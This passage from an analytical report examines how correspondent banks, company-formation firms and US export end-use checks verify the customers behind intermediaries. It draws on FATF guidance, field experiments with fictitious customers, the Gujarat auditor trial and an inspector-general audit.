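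The leverage helps only if the correspondent notices a problem, and monitoring systems look for departures from a customer's normal pattern. Here that pattern comes largely from what the respondent, Harbour Bank, declared at the start. If Harbour Bank had described itself as a bank for foreign companies that move large sums, a payment of 6 million dollars to a consultancy might not have raised an alert. This makes a respondent whose business is steadily bad from the first day harder to catch than a sound one that goes bad later. To catch it, the correspondent would have to question the declared business, which is a decision for senior managers, who also see how much the account earns.

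The 6-million-dollar customer may be one of Harbour Bank's best, so in its reply the bank, like the reseller, is vouching for someone who pays it. The bank may also be unable to answer fully. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that some countries still restrict banks from sending customers' names and balances across borders, even to their own head offices.

The correspondent may also see only some of the payments. The Basel Committee suggests that respondents consider keeping accounts with more than one correspondent, so that they can keep making payments if they lose one. That is sensible, but if Harbour Bank splits the 6 million dollars evenly among three correspondents, each sees only 2 million.

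### Banks behind the respondent

FATF expects Harbour Bank to tell the correspondent about its nested relationships and where the nested banks do business. Harbour Bank should also format its messages so that every party appears. The correspondent should understand how Harbour Bank controls these relationships and look for any that Harbour Bank hasn't disclosed.

A correspondent doesn't necessarily learn which banks its customer bank serves. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants correspondents to require disclosure of these relationships when they open the account and at later reviews, but adds in a footnote that this needn't include a list. The Wolfsberg Group asks for "reasonable steps" to understand the types of institutions served, which may include their location and the scale of the services. So the correspondent may have a record that Harbour Bank serves "four savings banks,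 all domestic" without knowing that one is Village Savings. It should see that name later in payment messages. It can also find undisclosed nesting by checking those messages for banks that Harbour Bank never mentioned.

Harbour Bank should have some of the missing detail. If Village Savings is in a different country from Harbour Bank, Harbour Bank is a correspondent too, and Recommendation 13 gives it the same duties toward Village Savings that the New York bank has toward Harbour Bank. These extra duties apply only across borders, so if both banks are in the same country, Recommendation 13 adds nothing to the ordinary due diligence that Harbour Bank would do on any customer.

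That exemption may be reasonable. One factor the Basel Committee lists for judging a nested relationship is whether the nested bank is in the respondent's own country, because the respondent may know that country well. Harbour Bank's staff may have visited Village Savings and met its managers, and the New York bank couldn't easily learn as much from documents. But a request for information about the furniture maker has to pass through both banks, and the answer has to come back through them. Either bank can delay the request or leave out part of the answer.

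Regulators are stricter about chains when the person at the far end counts as the bank's own customer. Some countries let a bank accept another institution's identity check for a new customer. The Basel Committee says that the accepting bank should obtain the underlying information immediately and remains fully responsible. It treats a "chain of reliance", where the other institution relied on someone else in turn, as an added risk to identify and reduce, and some countries prohibit such chains. But a furniture maker that reaches the New York bank through Village Savings and Harbour Bank isn't the New York bank's customer. The New York bank therefore doesn't have to check the furniture maker's identity, although the danger of laundered money passing through may be about the same.

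FATF suggests a simple way to restore some of the lost detail. Money transfer companies, which take in cash in one place and pay it out in another, often use one bank account for both their own bills and their customers' transfers. FATF proposes that banks ask them to open a separate account for each, and it also mentions separate accounts for nested relationships. If Harbour Bank runs the savings banks' payments through a dedicated account, the correspondent can see the size and pattern of the nested business without asking anyone.

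### A form with 110 questions

Correspondents commonly start examining a respondent's controls with a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group. Sayre (2018) reports that it grew from 28 questions in 2014 to 110 in February 2018, in direct response to higher regulatory expectations. Version 1.4 (Wolfsberg Group, 2023) covers ownership, products, customers, bribery, sanctions and monitoring. The respondent states, for example, whether it verifies beneficial owners, visits high-risk companies and can promptly answer other banks' requests for information.

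In several questions about nesting, the respondent states whether it serves domestic banks, foreign banks and money transfer companies, whether it lets them serve others in turn, and whether it has "processes and procedures in place to identify" those downstream relationships. It can answer them all without naming a downstream bank. It is useful for the correspondent to learn that Harbour Bank has a way of finding out about Village Savings, but the answers need not include any information about Village Savings itself.

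The completed form is an attestation. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *CBDDQ/FCCQ FAQs V3.0*, the head of the respondent's correspondent banking business, or an equivalent, and its senior officer for money laundering or financial crime must both sign it. The group recommends updating the form every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a material change. If Village Savings opens its account with Harbour Bank in February and nobody considers the change material, the form might therefore not mention Village Savings until the following year.

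Some answers do little to help a correspondent tell an honest bank from a dishonest one at the start. One question is whether the respondent has controls against "stripping", the removal of sanctions-relevant details from payment messages. A bank that strips messages on purpose is unlikely to admit it. The answer may still matter later, because the respondent will find it harder to plead a misunderstanding once two senior officers have signed it.

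Correspondents can also obtain completed questionnaires from shared databases known as "KYC utilities". A respondent with 20 correspondents then fills in one form instead of 20, but any mistake in it reaches all 20. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does not object in principle to the use of these databases, as long as the correspondent keeps final responsibility. It describes an industry questionnaire as a starting point and warns banks not to treat due diligence as a "paper-gathering exercise".

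Experiments with fictitious customers are better evidence than any guidance of whether banks heed the warning. The longer form fits the prediction that heavier liability leads firms to examine their remaining customers more closely. But it is weak support, because the number of questions nearly quadrupled in four years and banks are very unlikely to have become four times as good at catching launderers.

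### Sending the name with the money

Questionnaires describe the respondent bank, and requests for information come late. The correspondent can also learn about the customer from details attached to each payment, which FATF's Recommendation 16, often called the "travel rule", requires. The payer's bank puts them in the payment message, and the banks in between pass them on and check for missing information.

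The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says a correspondent bank should look for problems including fields that are filled in but meaningless, such as "one of my customers" or a string of random characters. The correspondent can also examine a few transactions closely to see how reliable the respondent's controls are. The respondent remains responsible for verifying the payer's details, which the other banks pass along. If none of them changes the message, a bank later in the chain can read exactly what the first one wrote.

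In June 2025, FATF (2025) tightened the standard by clarifying who must put the information into the payment message and who must keep it unchanged. The payment chain now begins with the institution that receives the customer's instruction, which may be a payment app rather than the bank that holds the money. For cross-border person-to-person payments above 1,000 dollars or euros, the message must follow a standard format that includes name, address and date of birth.

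FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* requires the institution that starts the payment to verify the payer's name, account number, address and date of birth, and an identifying code if the payer is a company. For the payee, the country and town are enough for an address, and no date of birth is necessary. The payee's institution must run "alignment checks" to detect payments going to the wrong person. Account numbers must not hide which institution services the account, or in which country.

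It will be some time before these changes help correspondent banks everywhere, because countries have until the end of 2030 to apply them and FATF (2026) was still collecting comments on the draft guidance in August 2026. National rules also differ. For example, the US version of the travel rule applies to transfers of 3,000 dollars or more, three times FATF's threshold (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Even with full compliance, a correspondent may not know who owns the company sending a payment. A shell company has a real registered name and address, so its payments can pass every check on a message's format. The identifying code for companies helps a correspondent tell apart firms with similar names, but it doesn't reveal who is behind them. The travel rule keeps information from being lost on the way. If Village Savings never found out who owns the furniture maker, the correspondent won't learn it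 from the payment message, even if the message includes everything Village Savings collected.

Payment chains are also getting longer. FATF's draft warns that when outside processors deal with the customer, the institutions that hold the accounts may no longer see the whole chain. The Wolfsberg Group (2026) says that payment companies that aren't banks often bundle payments or settle only the net amount, and that the many parties between payer and payee make it harder for banks in the middle to monitor and screen payments. If an app's customers send 300,000 dollars from one country to another and receive 280,000 dollars back on the same day, the app can settle with one transfer of 20,000 dollars. Unless the details of the underlying payments travel separately, the correspondent bank sees only a 20,000 dollar transfer in the app's name, not the 580,000 dollars of customer payments behind it.

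Longer messages also burden honest people. RUSI's *Getting the Financial Action Task Force's Travel Rule Right* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, welcomes FATF's plans but warns that without safeguards they may undermine access to the financial system. FATF seems to share this concern, cautioning in the draft that enforcing more than the standard prescribes could raise the cost of payments and exclude people without making the rule more effective.

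### Closing the account

A correspondent that doesn't trust its respondent's customers can also close the respondent's account. Berkovic writes in *Correspondent Banking Due Diligence*, a software vendor's guide, that the number of correspondent relationships worldwide has fallen by roughly 30 per cent since 2011. The figure is second-hand, from a 2023 Reserve Bank of Australia bulletin that drew on data from the Bank for International Settlements, and a count of relationships can't show why they ended.

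The cause is in dispute. FATF's 2016 guidance drew partly on a questionnaire it sent to banks and money transfer companies in late 2015. Respondents to such surveys gave many reasons for leaving: low profits, fear for their reputation, large fines, the cost of complying with conflicting rules, changing sanctions and confusion over customers' customers. FATF concluded that rules against money laundering were only one of many factors. It also cited a 2016 survey by Dow Jones and ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, in which some banks reported leaving purely because of profits, whatever the risk.

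Both sides have reason to shade the account. FATF wrote the standards whose side effects are at issue, and it would prefer that other things caused the closures. Banks may find it more comfortable to blame regulators than to admit that a poor country's banks weren't worth the trouble. Stated reasons are weak evidence here anyway, because "regulation" and "profit" aren't really separate explanations. An invented account shows the difficulty (all figures are dollars per year):

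| Situation | Revenue | Cost of checks | Expected penalties | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Regulators demand closer checks | 60,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | −5,000 |
| Fines rise | 60,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | −5,000 |
| The respondent sends less business | 45,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | −5,000 |

In each of the last three rows, the correspondent loses 5,000 dollars a year on the account and closes it. When surveyed about the closure, the correspondent can truthfully answer that the account was unprofitable, although regulators caused the loss in two of the three cases.

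Comparing countries over time can give better evidence than asking banks. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and a listing should raise the cost of checks and the expected penalties from a known date. If payments to a newly listed country fall while payments to similar unlisted countries don't, lower demand is a less likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because FATF lists countries for having weak controls, and they may have other problems at the same time. A fall could also include some criminal payments that regulators want to stop.

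Whatever the cause, banks are most likely to drop small respondents. Much of the cost of reviewing a respondent is the same whatever its size, so a bank would keep one that brings in 600,000 dollars in every row of the table, though it might be far riskier than a small one. The ACAMS finding that some banks end relationships for profit reasons, regardless of risk, fits the prediction that firms drop customers who bring in little money. It doesn't show the other half of that prediction, that heavier liability causes firms to drop them.

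Closing an account can also weaken the remaining checks. FATF is concerned that payments move into less regulated channels, where nobody records them. In its summary of the guidance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) says that de-risking can increase exposure to money laundering and terrorist financing, which the rules are supposed to reduce. A bank that loses its account may also nest beneath a larger bank in the region. If Harbour Bank does that, the number of correspondent relationships falls, but the furniture maker's 40,000 dollars still arrives in New York. The correspondent there replaces its full file on Harbour Bank with a line about "small banks in neighbouring countries", and Village Savings is now three links away from it instead of two.

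A correspondent bank's threat to close a respondent bank's account can affect the respondent's customers even if the correspondent never closes it. FATF describes a "cascade" in which respondents close their own riskiest accounts to keep their correspondents. Some of the customers who lose accounts will be launderers, but others will be honest money transfer companies in a category the correspondent dislikes.

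To discourage this, FATF tells correspondents to try other measures before they end a relationship, such as refusing a particular transaction, limiting the services they offer or giving the respondent time to fix its controls. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adds real-time monitoring, tests of sample transactions and visits. FATF declined to publish a definitive list of high-risk relationships because it feared that banks would apply it mechanically and drop everyone on it. But the correspondent pays for the extra checks. The one in the table is already losing 5,000 dollars a year, and a visit to Harbour Bank would increase that loss, which it could end by closing the account.

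## Do intermediaries do the checks when someone tests them?

Researchers can estimate how often intermediaries do the checks by posing as customers, sending many firms the same request and recording which ask for identification. Guidance describes only the checks that banks and resellers should make, and court cases reveal only some of the failures, because others go unnoticed.

The largest tests of this kind involve company-formation firms, which register companies for other people. For a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, a customer can buy a shell company, which has no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find a shell company's beneficial owner. Hardly any public registry recorded beneficial owners in 2012, so if the formation firm didn't ask who the owner was, usually nobody did.

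### 7,466 requests for a company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games* (a 2012 report, followed by a book in 2014), tested 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, almost half in the United States. They wrote as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company in order to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In nearly every email, they asked what identity documents the firm would need. If a firm replied without answering, they asked again.

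Each firm received a version of the email chosen at random. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions added a sign of corruption or terrorism, mentioned the rules or offered extra money. Because the assignment was random, any difference in the answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

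Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document. That includes the 22 per cent that asked for no identification at all. The rest split about evenly between firms that asked for a certified copy and firms that refused the business. One firm offered an apparent terrorist financier anonymity "for an extra $25."

About 60 per cent of the emails got no reply. To test whether the silent firms were screening out suspicious strangers, the researchers wrote to them again under another name and asked only whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that message too, so most of them probably don't answer unknown foreigners at all.

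Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer that requires no identification. Outside the US sample it was 12, counting firms that didn't reply as following the rules. If firms decide independently, someone who writes to 20 of them at that rate has about an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one such offer, close to the 88 per cent in the invented example of 20 resellers.

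### Warnings, threats and extra money

In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Papua New Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table gives the results for the international sample, as percentages of all emails sent.

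| Version of the email | Offer, no identification | Offer, some identification | Offer, certified identification | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Sign of corruption | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Sign of terrorism | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| FATF's rule mentioned | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Rule and penalties mentioned | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
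| Extra payment offered | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

An apparently corrupt customer was as likely as the control to get an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues stress that firms were also less likely to demand certified papers from him, but most of that drop occurred because fewer firms replied to him. Among the firms that replied, about 33 per cent wanted certified papers, against 34 per cent for the control. This comparison is less reliable than the table, because the customer's apparent corruption affected which firms replied. So the firms that were willing to deal with him checked him about as much as other customers, although the rules call for more scrutiny of risky customers.

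The terrorism signal had a larger effect. Anonymous offers fell significantly, mainly because more firms stayed silent, so some of the silence was screening. The firms that replied asked for certified papers about as often as in the control condition.

Telling firms about the rule by email made no clear difference, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. Ignorance was still common. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, mention a later survey in which only 30 per cent of formation firms had been briefed on the international rules.

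Mentioning penalties from FATF didn't significantly reduce anonymous offers either, perhaps because FATF puts pressure on countries and can't fine a formation firm. When emails to US firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority, anonymous offers fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails. But requests for any identification rose only from 1.9 to 2.5 per cent, while the share of unanswered emails rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The firms that reacted mostly stopped replying instead of starting to check. This resembles the fifth prediction in that firms withdrew, but the better checks it predicted didn't follow. However, a sentence in an email is a much weaker test than a change in the law.

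Offering extra money for confidentiality reduced demands for certified papers from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, so it seems to have made checks less thorough. It didn't lead more firms to offer to skip the check entirely. These anonymous offers fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The report's conclusion that a significant proportion of firms "can be bribed" is stronger than these figures support.

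### Tax havens did better than rich countries

A customer had to approach an average of about 25 firms in tax havens to be offered an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas made no such offers. In the separate US sample, 41.5 per cent of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and only ten replies met the full standard. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to sell anonymous companies.

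This is probably because governments put the duty on different parties. Several tax havens license formation firms, require them to identify customers, and inspect their records, partly because richer countries pressed them to. The United States didn't license these firms. The difference fits the prediction that firms ask more when they have a positive duty to find out, but it isn't experimental evidence, since researchers can't assign firms to countries at random.

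Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the results with a database of each country's laws. Countries with stricter laws did better on average, but the laws statistically accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation between countries. The United States performed much worse than its laws would suggest. They also put the rich-country figure at around 10 firms, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

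The same paper reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Anonymous offers rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The list of firms had changed, so the small deterioration may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of new ownership laws.

Public ownership registers, a popular reform in that decade, let owners declare themselves without proof. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

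### Banks, and whose passport they want

Banks have more to lose than small formation firms, and regulators watch them more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) tested whether banks also check more carefully. This time the researchers formed a dozen real companies and asked for accounts in the companies' names. A conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes the design and early results in detail.

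The researchers sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, including the head office of every bank on the list kept by SWIFT, the network for international payment messages. They varied the home country of the company described in the email: Australia or New Zealand as the control, Bangladesh or Papua New Guinea to suggest corruption, Pakistan to suggest terrorism, and the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles as tax havens. Some emails mentioned rules or penalties, or said that the owner wouldn't reveal his identity. The amount of business stated in the emails ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

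Banks replied to 22.7 per cent of the emails. Only the demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan clearly changed how they treated a customer, and in both cases they refused more often. They didn't ask the risky customers they accepted for more proof, so in effect they applied the same procedure to everyone they took. The researchers described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who expected much larger effects. Findley and colleagues have since softened their wording a little. In the draft they called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but in the abstract to their replication data they describe them as moderately responsive, with small effects.

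The amount of business on offer made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the earlier calculation, in which a reseller weighs its margin against the expected penalty. Findley and colleagues attribute the result to "organisational scripts", fixed routines that staff apply to each new case. But managers may consider costs and fines when they write the routine, even if the clerk who answers the email does not. The experiment varied the customers, not the actual fines or the chance of detection, so it is good evidence against a fresh calculation for each customer but weaker evidence about whether heavier penalties would change the routine. Banks may also have doubted a stranger's claim to have handled 30 million dollars.

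The research assistants who wrote the emails represented the companies but didn't own them. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's, so those firms might have accepted the assistant's passport and filed a genuine document for the wrong person. Firms can easily make collecting a passport copy routine, but finding out whether the passport belongs to the person in control takes judgement.

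The experiment also covered about 7,000 intermediary firms that arrange accounts for customers, and these responded to risk even less than the banks did.

Firms can become stricter even when their basic duty doesn't change. According to UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), the same three researchers sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and formation firms, half in the names of sanctioned Russians. Sanctions from 2012 seem to have started working only after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when international scrutiny increased sharply. Either fear of enforcement or a new dislike of dealing with Russian officials may explain this.

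### Who pays the verifier?

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the terms on which the checker worked, whereas the email experiments changed the customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

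The system had strong formal safeguards. An auditor could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

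The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
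- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors a higher fee than the less accurate ones.

They also had engineers repeat some readings at plants under the old system. There, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures sat just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less likely to do this. The readings they reported were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those of auditors under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.)

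Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid it, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on reports it could believe. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure or loss of electricity, for plants far above the limit.

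The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even with repeat visits. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, the side deal in Tirole's factory example. Non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement.

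### From one link to several

Governments could apply the Gujarat scheme most directly to outside auditors who review resellers' customer checks. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry and repeat some of their work. The scheme would improve the resellers' own checks less, because a reseller can lose a sale by checking a customer, even when the check is free.

Repeat inspections also require that the thing being inspected stays in place. Engineers can measure the same chimney again ten days later, and they could probably recheck the serial numbers in a server rack, unless someone has moved the servers. Rechecking who is behind a rented account would be harder. The Gujarat regulator could also shut down a plant, whereas a government that controls exports often has no such power over a user abroad.

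The email experiments measured whether firms ask for documents, not whether they would catch a criminal. The fictitious consultants never bought a company, so a firm that said it needed no papers might have wanted some before completing the sale, and a firm that asked for a passport might have accepted a forgery. A few real purchases suggest that the offers were genuine. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes how a journalist bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The Belize firm required identification and the Delaware firm did not.

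Each email also tested only one link in the chain. Someone who buys an anonymous company in Delaware can take its genuine registration certificate to a bank, which may or may not ask who owns it. The researchers didn't follow an anonymous company from the formation firm to the bank, so their results don't show how often the bank identifies an owner the formation firm didn't. Multiplying the two failure rates to estimate how often both checks fail would give the wrong answer if the bank copies the formation firm's check.

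## What do export end-use checks reach, and what do they find?

A government that doubts what a chain of sellers tells it can send an official to inspect the goods, as the United States does through end-use checks. The official doesn't have to rely on copied certificates or on resellers to ask questions, so these checks should weaken less than most as the chain grows longer. But someone has to pick the right warehouse, the owner has to let the official in, and the findings have to reach people who will act on them.

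### What the exporter can know

Suppose a US company sells 200 signal analysers, test instruments with civilian and military uses, to a distributor in Turkey. The exporter first checks the distributor's name against the government's lists of restricted parties. The main one is the Entity List, which names parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. The exporter then looks for red flags, and it may have the distributor sign a statement about who will use the instruments and for what.

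The exporter can do all this properly and still not learn who the users are. Distributors often buy for stock. On the day of the sale, 150 of the 200 analysers may have no buyer yet, so even a frank distributor can't name their users. By the time customers buy them, the exporter has been paid and the distributor has little reason to report who the customers are. Other distributors know their customers but won't name them, as in the Census Bureau's example.

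Screening also depends on an up-to-date list, because a barred company can buy through a new shell company. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The letter reports 465 additions in 2023, while the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports 142 in 2025. Warren was criticizing the administration, but additions are public, so a false claim would be easy to expose.

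The bureau has mostly let exporters design their own checks. Its officials told Senate staff that voluntary cooperation worked better than a rule that would have to fit both manufacturers and distributors, but the staff were unconvinced. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff, notes that none of four large US chip makers had a compliance programme that fully followed the bureau's advice. From fiscal 2022 to May 2024, the bureau reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. The bureau has since become stricter about advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

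### From a shipping record to a warehouse

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) divides an end-use check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

A specialist at the bureau first searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky transactions. The Turkish distributor might stand out because it had never bought test instruments before 2022. Once a supervisor approves the check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the bureau arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government.

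An export control officer, a bureau employee posted abroad, usually makes the visit. The officer tries to find out whether the company is a real business, whether it received the goods, and whether it has used them up or re-exported them. At the distributor, the officer might find 50 analysers on the shelves and a ledger listing the 60 customers who bought the rest. The officer would then have the names that the exporter lacked, but confirming them would take up to 60 more visits.

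The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the user is complying with the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find it. The specialist has five days to enter the results in the bureau's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

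A favourable rating requires no further action. After either of the other two ratings, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list, so that any licence application naming it is screened more closely. An unfavourable rating also requires an investigative lead, the first stage of a possible case. Agents may then visit the exporter to find out what it knew. A bureau official told Senate staff that if the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, agents try to "knowledge them up", which makes it harder for the firm to plead ignorance next time.

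After an unverified rating, the specialist may nominate the company for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy officials could not confirm through an end-use check. Exporters may still sell to a listed company, but they can't use licence exceptions. For goods that need no licence, the rules rely on a signed statement about the end use, which the exporter must obtain first.

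The bureau can visit before it decides on a licence (a pre-licence check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). Only a pre-licence check can stop the sale. In fiscal 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, of which 54 were pre-licence and 1,786 (97 per cent) were post-shipment. Once the goods have left, the bureau can still punish someone or obstruct the next shipment, but it may not be able to get the goods back.

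### What 676 checks found

The Inspector General's office, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, studied the 2,988 checks the bureau made from October 2021 to September 2023. The bureau's records marked 676 as primarily related to Russia and Belarus. Because the bureau was refusing licences for most sales to Russia and Belarus after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the specialists concentrated on goods that might get there through other countries.

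| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 (82.2%) | 2 (1.1%) | 29 (16.7%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (79.9%) | 36 (7.2%) | 65 (12.9%) | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

(The Senate staff counted 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years. Neither report explains the difference, but the Senate figure probably uses a wider definition.)

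The 5.6 per cent covers only shipments that specialists chose because they looked suspicious, so it does not measure the share of all shipments that buyers diverted. It also depends heavily on how well the specialists chose. Suppose buyers divert 300 of the 10,000 shipments sent to a region, or 3 per cent, and specialists check 100. If they pick at random, they should find about three diversions. If they are good at spotting trouble, they might find 20. If smugglers know what specialists look for and use established companies with ordinary orders, the specialists might find only one.

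For the same reason, the rise in unfavourable ratings from 1.1 to 7.2 per cent may mean that diversion increased, that the specialists got better at finding it, or both.

The rate is uncertain even for the 676 checks. The share with signs of a violation was 5.6 per cent if none of the 94 unverified companies diverted anything, and 19.5 per cent if all of them did. Some of the 544 favourable ratings may also be wrong. Senate staff say a favourable rating means that officials detected no violation, a weaker claim than the audit's "full compliance". An officer who sees an instrument during a check also can't say where it will be a few months later.

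To estimate the true diversion rate, the bureau would have to check some shipments at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Random checks would take a lot of work to find a few cases. If 3 per cent of shipments were diverted, 200 random visits would uncover about six cases, and one officer makes fewer than 200 visits in a typical year. But without some random checks, the bureau can't tell whether its targeting finds more diversion than random selection would. The auditors concluded that the bureau had no real way to measure how far end-use checks improve compliance.

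They also calculated that checks reach less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year. The bureau objected that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, don't merit a security visit. That objection is fair. The number of shipments of controlled or high-priority goods would be a better denominator, but the bureau didn't supply it in its reply.

### How the specialists chose, and what they kept

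Eight specialists selected the checks. The bureau has written targeting priorities, but most of the specialists didn't mention using them when the auditors asked about their methods, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they had picked one shipment over another.

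They did much of this work by hand, using spreadsheets and millions of lines of shipping data. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The case system was originally meant for tracking investigations, and it can't combine data from several sources or suggest shipments to check. Other systems had similar problems. When Senate staff tried the bureau's licensing database in August 2024, they found that some searches required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated".

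The auditors then read 157 of the 676 files: all 38 unfavourable cases, all 94 unverified ones and 25 favourable ones they selected themselves. In 111 of these (71 per cent), the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. The 71 per cent doesn't necessarily apply to all 676 checks, because 84 per cent of the sample was unfavourable or unverified, compared with under 20 per cent overall. Still, evidence matters most in unfavourable and unverified cases, because someone may want to act on them.

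Much of the evidence did exist. When the auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents for 79 of the 111 checks, often from outside the case system. For seven checks, they couldn't find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors had sometimes decided final ratings without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers that officers had collected.

### Where the 94 unverified cases went

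In each of the 94 unverified cases, an officer tried and failed to confirm that a buyer was legitimate. The bureau says specialists should add such companies to the watch list within days of closing the check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared this standard with the actual dates.

| Added to the watch list | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly | 4 | 22 | 26 |
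| After 60 to 180 days | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After more than a year | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Never | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 29 | 65 | 94 |

Specialists added 28 per cent of the companies promptly, added 56 per cent at least 60 days late, and never added the remaining 16 per cent. The longest delay was 706 days. Specialists did better in the second year but still added only about a third of the 65 companies on time.

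Far fewer companies reached the public Unverified List, with none from fiscal 2022 and eight from fiscal 2023, or 8.5 per cent of the 94. Nomination isn't compulsory, so not all of the other 86 omissions were mistakes, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the companies in 19 of the cases. One company, supposedly the final recipient of a shipment to Hong Kong, didn't answer the bureau's request and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

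Exporters can consult only the public list, so one who carefully screened the Hong Kong company's name against the Unverified List would have found nothing, although a US official already knew that the company wasn't where it claimed to be. The internal watch list works when a company's name appears in a licence application, so it won't catch a company that buys goods needing no licence, or one that buys through a distributor nobody suspects.

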